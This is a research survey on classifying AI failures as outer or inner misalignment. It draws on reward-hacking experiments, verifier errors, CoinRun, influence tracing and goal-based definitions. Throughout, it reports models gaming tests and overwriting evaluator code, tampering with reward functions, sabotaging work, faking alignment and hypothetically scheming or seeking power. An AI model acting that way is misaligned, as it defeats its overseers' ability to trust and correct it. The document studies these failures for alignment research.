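On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the team trained on honest solutions without changing the instructions, the model hacked less often than it had before training. Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualised training on honest solutions led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A commenter thought this comparison was misleading, because the ordinary training kept the encouraging instructions, so the model might have learned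 to hack only when told to.

The team then trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But each model hacked more after recontextualised training than after training with the instructions unchanged.

The reasoning that came with the solutions probably explains this. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote correct code. Most of the reasoning looked less suspicious than that. In a random sample of ten examples that a reader requested, Azarbal judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

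#### Were the labels perfect?

One reader suspected that the team had missed some hacks, since it had used a language model to find them. Azarbal had also read many of the examples and searched their reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". She found and removed two or three hacks that the model had missed. The team had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where no judge was needed to tell a hack from an honest answer. So the final answers were probably as free of hacks as the team reported.

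Whether clean answers amount to good feedback is harder to settle. If good feedback means rewarding right actions, all 146 examples were good and the failure is inner misalignment. Turner thinks the training often reinforced the model "for the wrong reasons". By that standard, some of the feedback was bad and the failure is outer misalignment. The reasoning in about 47 of the examples included a stated intention to pass the tests, but how many of these reasons were wrong is debatable. Programmers usually want their code to pass its tests, so mentioning them may not reflect a bad motive.

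The experiment also doesn't show that the reasoning itself caused the effect. Several readers suggested training on the final code with the reasoning removed, and Azarbal agreed this would be informative. The team confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

#### Was there a distribution shift?

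The team drew the training and test problems from the same distribution, so they say the failure occurs without a distribution shift. A commenter disagreed because the training set contained no hacking responses, whereas the team didn't filter responses at test time. The two descriptions are compatible, since the distribution of responses can change even when the distribution of problems stays the same. But if filtering responses is enough to create a shift, any training that keeps only good answers creates one.

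Shah's test gives the same label on either description, since it asks only whether the feedback was good.

#### Good behaviour from bad feedback

Recontextualisation can also reduce the misbehaviour a model learns from mistaken feedback. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them as if the instructions had permitted it. The scoring rule still rewarded some misbehaviour by mistake, but models learned less of it in four settings, which included flattering users and overwriting the code that evaluated them.

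Classifying a failure as outer or inner misalignment doesn't always show how to fix it. A model that learned to flatter users because evaluators rewarded flattery is a clear case of outer misalignment, yet developers could reduce the flattery without improving the feedback.

### How much bad feedback makes a failure outer?

Most training sets contain some mistakes. If a single wrong reward were enough to classify a failure as outer misalignment, almost no failures in practice would count as inner misalignment. Shah accepts that his definition doesn't specify how many pieces of bad feedback are needed.

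The damage done by wrong rewards depends on more than how many there are, so a threshold such as 5% of rewards would not fully capture it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which a program called a verifier rewards answers that it accepts as correct. The paper uses 64 prompts, for each of which the verifier accepts the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. The experimenters varied how many prompts shared the *same* wrong answer, while keeping the rate of wrong acceptances fixed. Sharing reduced the exploitation of these errors in some conditions and increased it in others.

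It also matters whether the verifier is too generous or too strict. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a verifier that was too generous did more damage per unit of error than one that was too strict. But an earlier study that added random errors to school mathematics problems found that wrongly rejected answers were more harmful than wrongly accepted ones.

A threshold might also differ between behaviours of the same model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked it various questions in a coding context. Overall, it gave more misaligned answers as the share of insecure code rose. On some questions, however, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share, and it could also appear abruptly.

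#### When the share of bad feedback grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how the share of wrong rewards can change during training even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a policy's answers early on, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong.

| | Accepted | Wrong share of accepted | Correct and accepted |
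|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Later in training | 60% | 30% | 42% |

The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, while the share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 42%. If a failure counted as outer misalignment once 20% of positive rewards were wrong, the label could depend on when someone checked the rewards.

Moya and colleagues derive the condition for the wrong share, $q$, to grow. They use an idealised form of training that follows the reward gradient smoothly, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the policy's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. Then $q$ grows exactly when

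$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same. Wrong answers can therefore become more common partly because they are already common.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a complete record of the training can't show whether any accepted answers were wrong. If those answers had been correct, the verifier would have given the same rewards and training would have gone the same way. Applying Shah's test therefore requires someone to check the answers independently of the verifier. This takes a lot of work but is possible, because the answers already exist and can be examined.

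#### Mixed cases

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces outer misalignment to an incorrect specification and inner misalignment to an underspecified one. It also describes a failure that combines the two. Researchers trained AI systems in environments that rewarded minor misbehaviour, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the systems later occasionally tampered with their own code to change their reward function.

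The rewards for flattery were bad feedback, so Shah's test classifies the failure as outer misalignment. But the failure also required the systems to generalise from flattery to tampering, which is much worse. Shah's test doesn't measure how much the bad feedback and the generalisation each contributed, which would require looking at causes.

### Is the choice of training situations part of the specification?

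When developers give correct feedback on too narrow a range of situations, the resulting failure counts as inner misalignment under Shah's test. John Wentworth (2020) argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that it is outer misalignment, because he counted the training situations as part of the objective. On this view, outer alignment requires that every system that performs well in training also performs well in use.

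Wentworth's argument starts from the best possible policy in training,

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and the average covers only training situations. Suppose that training produces a policy that later behaves badly. If the policy was optimal in training, then the training objective gave top marks to a bad policy, which is outer misalignment. If it wasn't optimal, the training algorithm failed to optimise fully. Wentworth reserves inner misalignment for failures of optimisation, especially those in which a policy that is itself searching for ways to achieve a goal exploits flaws in the training algorithm.

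He illustrates this with human evolution, treating reproduction in the ancestral environment as the training objective. Birth control didn't exist there, so wanting it did no harm, and he counts its use today as an outer failure. Masturbation was possible there and presumably wasted some effort, so he counts it as an inner failure that more thorough optimisation would have removed.

By this definition, the CoinRun failure is outer misalignment, because running to the right was an excellent policy on the training levels. Both versions of the pull-request story are also outer misalignment if the system's requests earned as much reward as possible.

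The monster game is a less clear case. An agent that always preferred shields might miss a few apples even in short episodes, which would make it slightly worse than optimal. Under Wentworth's argument, the failure would then count as imperfect optimisation, even if the training loss was tiny. His definition needs a threshold for "optimal", much as Shah's needs one for the amount of bad feedback.

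#### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo replied that almost every failure would count as outer misalignment. Training environments are never identical to the real world, and developers can't simulate every kind of dangerous behaviour. Any bad behaviour that first appeared in use would therefore be classed as a fault in the training objective. Even if the behaviour had appeared in training and survived, one could blame the choice of training data for including too few examples of it.

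Wentworth answered that training and deployment don't have to match, as long as the system is robust to the shifts that developers care about. He thought some methods could achieve this, such as learning the causal structure of a problem. This shows that outer alignment might be achievable under his definition, but it is a weaker reply to Ngo's complaint, since any failure caused by a shift would still count as outer misalignment.

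At the time, Ngo preferred to call bad behaviour outer misalignment if the training reward "or a natural generalisation of it" would have scored the behaviour highly. Two years later, he pointed out that a reward may have several reasonable generalisations.

The two men eventually traced their disagreement to what they included in outer alignment: Ngo included only the reward function, while Wentworth also included the environment. Wentworth then added an update to his post. He accepted that the other side's definitions were reasonable, though he found the names misleading, and restated his argument with three requirements:

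$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalisation error} + \text{full optimisation} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alignment}.$$

On this version, CoinRun is a generalisation error and needs neither of the disputed labels.

#### Unlimited data

Evan Hubinger, who helped to introduce the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment, offered a different definition in the same discussion. He calls a reward function outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. The unlimited data includes everything the system will encounter in use. Under this definition, narrow training data is not a fault in the objective, but the problem of extending the reward to new situations remains, because the reward has to be defined for all of them.

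A commenter explained why it isn't enough to restrict Hubinger's definition to training situations. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for entering lava, but training contains no lava. The reward function would count as outer aligned because it encourages good behaviour throughout training. A robot that later drove into lava would count as inner aligned because it would be doing well according to that reward function. The disaster would therefore count as neither outer nor inner misalignment. Shah's test classifies it as inner misalignment because the feedback in training was good and the later behaviour was bad, even though it earned a high reward.

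### Reward specification and adequate policy learning

David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, has proposed replacing outer and inner alignment with two tasks, an idea he credits to Wentworth. *Reward specification* means finding a scoring function whose optimal and nearly optimal policies are desirable. *Adequate policy learning* means finding a policy that is nearly optimal under that function.

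The scoring function covers everything a policy might do, including in rare situations that never come up in training, and the training rewards are a sample from it. If a policy behaves well on the sample but badly elsewhere, the failure is one of policy learning, as long as the scoring function gives the bad behaviour a low score. CoinRun is an example, because its reward program correctly scores levels where the coin has been moved.

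Dalrymple's split doesn't depend on motives. A scheming system must eventually do something bad, and the scoring function can penalise the act without detecting the scheme. The split also doesn't separate incompetence from a wrong goal. Dalrymple imagines a system that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because it forgot that people need it. The result is fatal whether or not the system meant well, and he sees no clean definition of incompetence that would exclude such cases.

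To score every situation, the function needs a formal model of the world. A commenter objected that a system might notice differences between the model and the real world, then behave well in one and badly in the other. The commenter thought defining the environment well enough to prevent this looked hopelessly intractable. Dalrymple, who was more optimistic, suggested that if the model's probabilities were never off by more than one percentage point, this weakness could add only about a 1% chance of failure, though he wasn't sure the claim was formally correct.

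In the pull-request case, Dalrymple's two tasks leave the same ambiguity as the usual test. The farms are a failure of policy learning if the scoring function rewards usefulness, and a failure of reward specification if it rewards merges. Dalrymple leans towards calling both versions of the story failures of reward specification, because he thinks the scoring function was never properly defined. He considers the split really useful only when the objective is a program and people agree on how it applies to new situations.

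## Can a failure be sorted by what would have prevented it?

Shah's test depends on whether developers gave bad feedback, but bad feedback may not have caused the failure. Suppose a company finds 50 wrong rewards in its coding assistant's training record, corrects them, retrains the assistant and gets exactly the same misbehaviour. It would be odd to blame the misbehaviour on those 50 rewards.

Ngo's second proposal in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, which he labels "framing 1.5", sorts failures by their cause. Once training has stopped, a policy's behaviour in a new environment depends on the rewards it received and how it generalises from them. A failure is outer misalignment if incorrect rewards were the main cause, and inner misalignment if the learner's inductive biases were. Like Shah's test, this does not require extending the original reward to the new environment.

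Ngo expects incorrect rewards to be the more likely cause of misbehaviour when the test environment resembles the training environment, and inductive biases when the two are very different. He calls this classification rough because both factors contribute to everything a policy does. To be more precise, he suggests measuring how much developers would have needed to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer misalignment if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner misalignment if strong inductive biases would have caused it despite almost any change to the rewards.

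### The smallest change that works

Ngo gives no formula, but the idea is easy to write down. Let $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ be the rewards given in training, and let $A(r)$ be the policy that training on them produces. The smallest change that prevents the failure is

$$d = \min_{r'} \,\big\{\, \text{number of } i \text{ with } r'_i \neq r_i \;:\; A(r') \text{ is competent and does not misbehave} \,\big\}.$$

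The failure is outer misalignment if $d$ is at most some budget $k$, and inner misalignment if $d$ is larger or if no change works. The word "competent" rules out changes that prevent the misbehaviour by making the policy useless, such as setting every reward to zero.

As a toy example, suppose a coding assistant trains on 1,000 tasks and can learn one of two rules: always solve the problem, or edit the tests whenever they are unprotected. It adopts the rule with the higher score, which is the reward the rule earns in training plus a bonus that represents inductive bias.

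| | Case 1: solve | Case 1: edit | Case 2: solve | Case 2: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on tasks with protected tests | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Reward on tasks with unprotected tests | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Head start | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 915 | 920 | 904 | 950 |

In case 1, 20 tasks have unprotected tests, and a faulty checker always gives a point for editing them. Solving these tasks honestly earns only 12 points because some are too hard, so the assistant learns to edit tests. If the developers correct the checker's reward on six of the tasks, editing falls to 914 points and the assistant learns to solve problems instead. So $d = 6$ out of 1,000, and the failure is outer misalignment on any sensible budget.

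Case 2 is a failure of inner misalignment. Only four tasks have unprotected tests, and the checker is right about all of them, but the assistant still learns to edit tests because of a strong tendency it perhaps acquired in earlier training. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, changing them can't help, since honest solutions to those four tasks already earn the maximum and edits earn the minimum.

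The answer for case 2 depends on which changes are allowed. If the developers could give 13 points for each honest solution, solving would earn 952 points in total, more than editing would. That changes only four rewards, fewer than in case 1, but it is hard to describe as correcting a mistake.

The number of rewards changed can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to change them. If one faulty line in the checker caused all 20 errors in case 1, developers could fix them all by correcting that line. The supervisors of the simulated claw may have given thousands of wrong scores, but a second camera could have corrected most of them. Ngo writes of "easily-corrected" datapoints, which suggests that effort matters more than the count.

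### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right during training, so every policy that gets it also reaches the far right. A reward based on outcomes therefore can't favour getting the coin over running right. Increasing the reward for the coin also rewards running right more, and penalising the right-hand end also penalises getting the coin. Changing the rewards could produce a policy that seeks a moved coin only by luck, so the failure is inner misalignment. The human farms are inner misalignment for the same reason, because the useful requests were exactly the merged ones throughout training.

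Developers have to change the levels to separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in 2% of levels, and goal misgeneralisation fell further as they raised that share. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, read its chart as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that policies died or got stuck more often as the share rose, perhaps because they had learned that running right wasn't enough but couldn't yet do anything harder.

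*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says that moving the coin in 2% of training levels "prevents" the failure in CoinRun, which seems too strong if a third of the failures remained. But the paper also explains why a few moved coins may not be enough. Suppose the best possible reward on any level is at most 1, and the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can only be relied on to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, it could settle on the proxy-following policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, moving the coin in 1% of levels might change nothing. Whether training settles on the proxy depends on inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

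The paper tested this in three small maze games, with training levels drawn at random:

- A mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. It needed about 10% of levels with the cheese elsewhere.
- A mouse looked for cheese that was usually on a dish. About 1% of levels with the two apart was enough.
- A mouse collected keys to open chests. It needed about 10% of levels in which keys were plentiful and chests scarce.

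These thresholds also depended on the training method. When an adversary chose levels where the policy fell furthest short, 1% was enough in the corner game. The strongest adversary could edit levels and knew the best possible score on each, and policies trained with it largely avoided the failure at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In a further test, the right kind of edits could prevent the failure even when the original levels never separated the cheese from the corner.

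Moving the coin during training would therefore have been an easy way to reduce CoinRun's failure, although no change to the rewards would have helped. Calling the failure inner misalignment is misleading if people take that to mean it was hard to prevent. Someone could instead count moving the coin as a change to the training rewards, since the policy would then receive different rewards. The standard example of inner misalignment would then be outer misalignment, as it was under Wentworth's definition. To apply Ngo's proposal, we have to decide whether developers may change only the scores or also the situations they score.

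### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The surest way to find $d$ is to change some rewards, retrain and see what happens. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose six rewards from 1,000. Ngo suggests that developers might instead use methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

The standard estimate comes from influence functions. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\phi(\theta)$ a measure of the bad behaviour, and $\ell(\theta, z_m)$ the training loss on example $z_m$. If training gives that example slightly more weight, the behaviour changes at a rate of

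$$-\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z_m),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Roughly, an example has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that increases the behaviour. Developers could rank all the examples this way, correct those at the top and retrain to check.

#### When exact answers are possible

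For very simple learners, researchers can calculate the exact effect of changing a reward. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated driving agent that stores its estimates in a table, with one number for each combination of situation and action. They logged every update, so they could replay the log with chosen events left out, or with the events kept and only their penalties removed.

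The agent trained with all its penalties reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When the team removed the penalties from the final stage of training, the agent reached it from none of them. The team examined 47 decisions made shortly before a failure and looked for the smallest group of logged events that would make the successful agent change its choice. A single event was enough for 25 of the decisions.

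In one case, the agent braked and steered left at a junction because driving straight on had once taken it off the road, in training episode 435. It preferred braking by a margin of 6.14. Removing only the penalty for leaving the road cut that margin to 0.48, so the agent still braked. Removing the whole event reversed the choice, by a margin of 1.49. A single event can therefore affect a decision through more than its penalty. Here, leaving the road had also ended the episode, which taught the agent that it would receive no further reward if it drove on.

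These results show how good rewards prevented bad decisions, whereas Ngo's measure concerns wrong rewards that caused them. The same replay could work for either. But the effects of an event are easy to find in a table, which keeps each situation mostly separate, whereas each update to a neural network can change behaviour everywhere.

#### Two answers to "what if?"

Replaying a log also assumes that later training would have been the same. In reinforcement learning, a policy's behaviour determines which situations it encounters next, so changing an early reward can change the rest of training. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes the effect of a change when the later data stay fixed from its effect when the altered learner collects new data.

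Suppose an agent's tendency to cheat starts at 0. On Monday it cheats and wrongly gets +1, which raises the tendency to 1. It therefore cheats again on Tuesday, when a supervisor catches it and gives it −5, leaving the tendency at −4. If we correct Monday's reward to 0 but keep Tuesday's record, the tendency ends at −5, so the wrong reward seems to have encouraged cheating. But without that reward, the agent might not have cheated on Tuesday and been penalized. In that case, its tendency would have stayed at 0, so the wrong reward ended up *discouraging* cheating.

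Rege gives a formal example in which the two effects have opposite signs, and proves that replays alone can't generally recover the second effect. Ngo's question about what would have prevented a failure seems to concern the second effect, because giving different rewards would also have changed the training run.

Many existing methods cover even less. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method from 2025 that estimates which training records made a policy more likely to take a particular action, but only within one round of training. It misses how an update changes the data the policy collects in later rounds. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the measurement across several rounds.

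#### How well does tracing work on language models?

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested tracing methods on a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model received a bonus reward for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". In a closely matched setup, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect, so the bonus did strengthen the behaviour. But in the first run, the model retrained without the rewarded answers still said "QZXBT" about 65% of the time, because a short round of supervised training had already taught it the association.

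The tracing methods did much worse at finding those answers. They found the training steps in which the model learned something, but within those steps they were barely better than chance at finding the answers responsible. About 40% of their top picks were correct, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking steps by the size of their updates did about as well without using any information about the behaviour. Results for individual answers also varied between runs, and even between fresh samples from the same model.

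Tracing has been more successful with supervised training on fixed data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. It then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a set of mostly unrelated questions. The team removed 20% of the examples in several ways and retrained:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
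|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The influence scores clearly contained some information, but removing the 1,180 most influential examples prevented little of the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) produced roughly the full effect. *Concept Influence* (2026) also checked its rankings by retraining on mixtures of harmless and misaligned data, and found that some misaligned examples did more harm than others.

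Shah's test and Ngo's can give different results for the bad-advice model. Under Shah's test, the failure is outer misalignment because every training example was wrong. Under Ngo's, the result depends on what we count. If we count examples, the failure seems to be inner misalignment, since even a few hundred bad ones were enough to cause it. However, removing the other bad examples isn't the same as correcting them, and thousands of examples of good advice might have diluted the bad ones that remained. If we count effort, the failure is outer misalignment, because the developers could have avoided it by choosing a different dataset.

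### Predicting behaviour from training history

Developers could also predict the results of different training histories to estimate what would have prevented a failure. Brown and Young make such predictions without assuming that any goal is correct. They ask which unfamiliar objects an agent will pursue, given the objects that earned it rewards.

In a maze, each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then learned to reach a second object. The first analysis covered 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. Agents that had also trained with irrelevant objects in the maze brought the total to 298. Brown and Young tested agents in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object they reached first in 100 attempts.

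The agents had consistent preferences, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would pick more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure measures how consistent the agents were, not how well their training history predicts their choices.

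Shapes generally had more effect than colours, and crosses had the most effect of any shape. First-stage goals still mattered after the second stage, even when the two goals had no features in common. If they shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

#### Latent policy gradients

To predict preferences from training, Brown and Young simulate a much simpler learner. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. If $\phi$ lists an object's features, its value to the agent is

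$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how readily the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The agent is more likely to pursue objects with higher values. Training on a goal with features $\phi$ raises that goal's value to a fixed level $1/\tau$, approximately by the update

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi.$$

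Suppose $1/\tau = 5$, and $S$ gives each shape a weight of 2 and each colour a weight of 1, with no confusion between features. An agent trains on red crosses and then on red diamonds.

| | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| After red crosses | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After red diamonds too | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

After the first stage, the agent prefers a blue cross, worth 4, to a red ring, worth 1. It still prefers the cross after the second stage, which contained no crosses. If the developers had wanted the agent to follow colour, they could have kept adding stages with red objects of new shapes. By the same formula, red would overtake the cross only in the eighth stage. The formula therefore gives a version of Ngo's measure, counted in stages of training instead of corrected rewards.

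Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers, including $S$ and $\tau$, to all 298 agents. Their method predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives they tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the method may not fully capture the effects of order. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, using one type of network in one kind of maze. Nobody knows whether such a short list of features could describe what a language model learns.

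In this method, the goals that earned rewards and the matrix $S$ together determine each preference. The agent in the example follows the cross both because red crosses earned rewards and because it learns shapes more readily than colours.

### The same rewards under different instructions

Instructions given during training can change how a model generalises, even when the rewards stay the same. The main evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarised in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The team first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned more broadly. It would sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned.

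Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats and earns rewards for it, but is less likely to become misaligned in other ways. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to defy its developers. Experiments with supervised training fit this explanation. Paulo and colleagues note that models trained on insecure code didn't become broadly misaligned when told the code was for educational purposes.

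Rewards for cheating are incorrect, and preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment, so by Ngo's test the failure looks like outer misalignment. Yet developers could also reduce the wider misalignment by changing the instructions and leaving every incorrect reward in place. Conversely, in the perfect-labels experiment, changing the instructions meant that training on correct, honest solutions led to more cheating.

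Yudelson and Ivanov report that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the broader misalignment in open models. The models consistently cheated, but only some models and runs showed the broader misalignment, and even the highest rates were only about 4% to 12%.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in a wider range of coding environments. They left out the documents about cheating, so the models had to discover the cheats by trial and error. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither showed signs of new misalignment beyond cheating, on tests that included the Anthropic team's own. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation, telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was completely unacceptable. It cheated less for a while, then went back to cheating, but still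 didn't become misaligned in other ways.

Both models do become broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so they aren't immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may have taught the Anthropic model to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character, while their own models may have learned separate tricks. They also say their training may have been too weak or too focused on software.

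If the documents do matter, the same incorrect rewards cause broad misalignment in a model that has read them and little or none in one that hasn't. In that case, correcting the rewards, changing the instructions and leaving out the documents might each have prevented the Anthropic model's failure. What a model read before reinforcement learning counts as inductive bias here, since it isn't part of the data or rewards in that stage.

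### Is there one main cause?

When several changes would each have prevented a failure, there may be no fact about which was the main cause. In case 1 of the toy example, the faulty checker gave test-editing an advantage of eight points, and inductive bias gave honest solving a head start of three. Either correcting six rewards or raising the head start to nine would have prevented the failure. The checker was harmful only because the head start was small, so it makes little sense to say the checker caused some fixed percentage of the failure.

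A 2023 essay, *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, proposes considering the reward function, the training environment and the learning algorithm separately and listing every point of failure, instead of choosing one label. In one experiment, AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to throw a ramp out of the play area, where the seekers couldn't use it. People usually call this a misspecified reward, but the developers could also have fixed the glitch in the game's physics that made it possible.

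The essay applies the same approach to CoinRun and suggests that a larger reward for reaching the coin quickly might have helped. This seems unlikely, because the fastest way to the coin was also the fastest way to the end of the level. A list of possible improvements is useful only if someone checks that each one would have changed the outcome.

A different objection, from a commenter, is that a list of root causes doesn't help much with planning. Someone building a safe AI system wants to divide the problem into parts that would add up to a solution if each were solved. Explaining one past failure may not provide such a division.

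Researchers may eventually be able to compare causes more directly. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how parts of a trained network respond to small changes in its starting situations, its rewards or the rules of its environment. The paper tests only changes to the starting situations, in a small cheese-finding game. A network's response to a tiny change also may not show how large a change would have been needed to prevent a failure.

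Ngo points out that the boundary between the two categories will move as developers get better at assigning rewards. Rewards currently depend on what a policy does, but some researchers have proposed rewards that also depend on the activity inside its network. In CoinRun, such a reward might favour policies that track the coin over those that track the wall, even if the coin never moved. If that worked, better rewards could have prevented the failure, so it would count as outer misalignment.

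Ngo considers this an advantage of his definition, because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it. But the label then depends partly on the developers' tools. Two companies could train identical policies on identical levels and see both run past the same coin. The failure would be outer misalignment only at the company that knew how to reward a network's internal activity.

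## Can misalignment be defined by what the system is trying to do?

Two companies that trained identical policies could disagree about whether the failure was outer or inner misalignment and still agree about what the policies were trying to do. For this reason, "framing 2" in Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* defines misalignment by the policy's goals and considers the training rewards only afterwards.

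Ngo defines a goal as a network's internal representation of some feature of outcomes. The representation must correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. The feature can belong to a whole course of events as well as to its end. For example, the goal "never steal money" concerns how the policy reaches an outcome. A policy that never estimates the value of outcomes, even implicitly while planning, has no goals, so he counts it as neither aligned nor misaligned.

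A *final goal* is a feature that still correlates with the value estimates after controlling for other features. An *instrumental goal* correlates much less after the same controls, because its estimated value comes mainly from what it leads to. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences.

Suppose a researcher could read the values that two pull-request systems give to four outcomes:

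| Outcome | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and merged | 10 | 10 |
| Useful but rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Useless but merged | 10 | 0 |
| Useless and rejected | 0 | 0 |

The first system's final goal is to get requests merged, and it pursues usefulness only as a way to do that. Once we know whether programmers merged a request, its usefulness makes no difference to this system. The second system's final goal is usefulness. In training, programmers merged exactly the useful requests, so only the cases in the first and last rows occurred and the two systems behaved alike.

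If people wanted useful code, the first system is misaligned, even if it never gets the chance to build a human farm. We can conclude this without deciding whether the original reward was for merges or for usefulness.

The developers' reward may itself confuse means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The programmers cared about merges only as a sign of useful code, but giving a point for each merge has the same effect on training as it would if they wanted merges for their own sake.

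### Three reasons to expect misaligned goals

Ngo then brings back the outer/inner division, calling misaligned goals an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented them, and an inner failure to the extent that inductive biases would have produced them anyway. Like his causal test, this has the problem that someone must decide which changes to the rewards are allowed. He again treats tampering separately, and doubts that it explains much, because it is so complicated that he would expect it only from agents that were already misaligned.

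He gives three reasons why highly capable policies might have strong inductive biases towards misaligned goals:

- Policies with many different misaligned goals could earn as much training reward as an aligned policy by acting deceptively. The scheming version of the pull-request system did this.
- A policy that can do many kinds of task will have many ways to extend its final goals to very unfamiliar ones, and developers will have little control over which it adopts.
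- Small differences between a policy's final goals and human preferences could lead it to pursue harmful means that serve almost any goal, such as gaining power.

The second reason closely resembles the problem with extending a reward, since the policy may have settled on any of several reasonable extensions.

### What would researchers have to measure?

To apply the definition, researchers would have to find the features that a network represents, find its value estimates, and check which features still matter when the others are held fixed. Researchers have made the most progress on the first step. They have found parts of image networks that respond to curves, wheels and dog heads. DeepMind found neurons in a policy for the video game Quake III that track important events, including one that activates when the agent's flag is taken and another when a teammate holds a flag.

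Nobody knows exactly how those neurons affect what the policy does. Ngo thinks it would be very strange if the network didn't somehow represent that a teammate holding a flag is better than losing your own flag. He considers language models a harder case, and wrote in 2022 that nobody knew whether GPT-3 estimated the value of different ways a conversation could go.

Value estimates can be misleading about a system's goal even when they are easy to find. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates made the end wall look like the goal, but once the wall was permeable, the policy ran through it.

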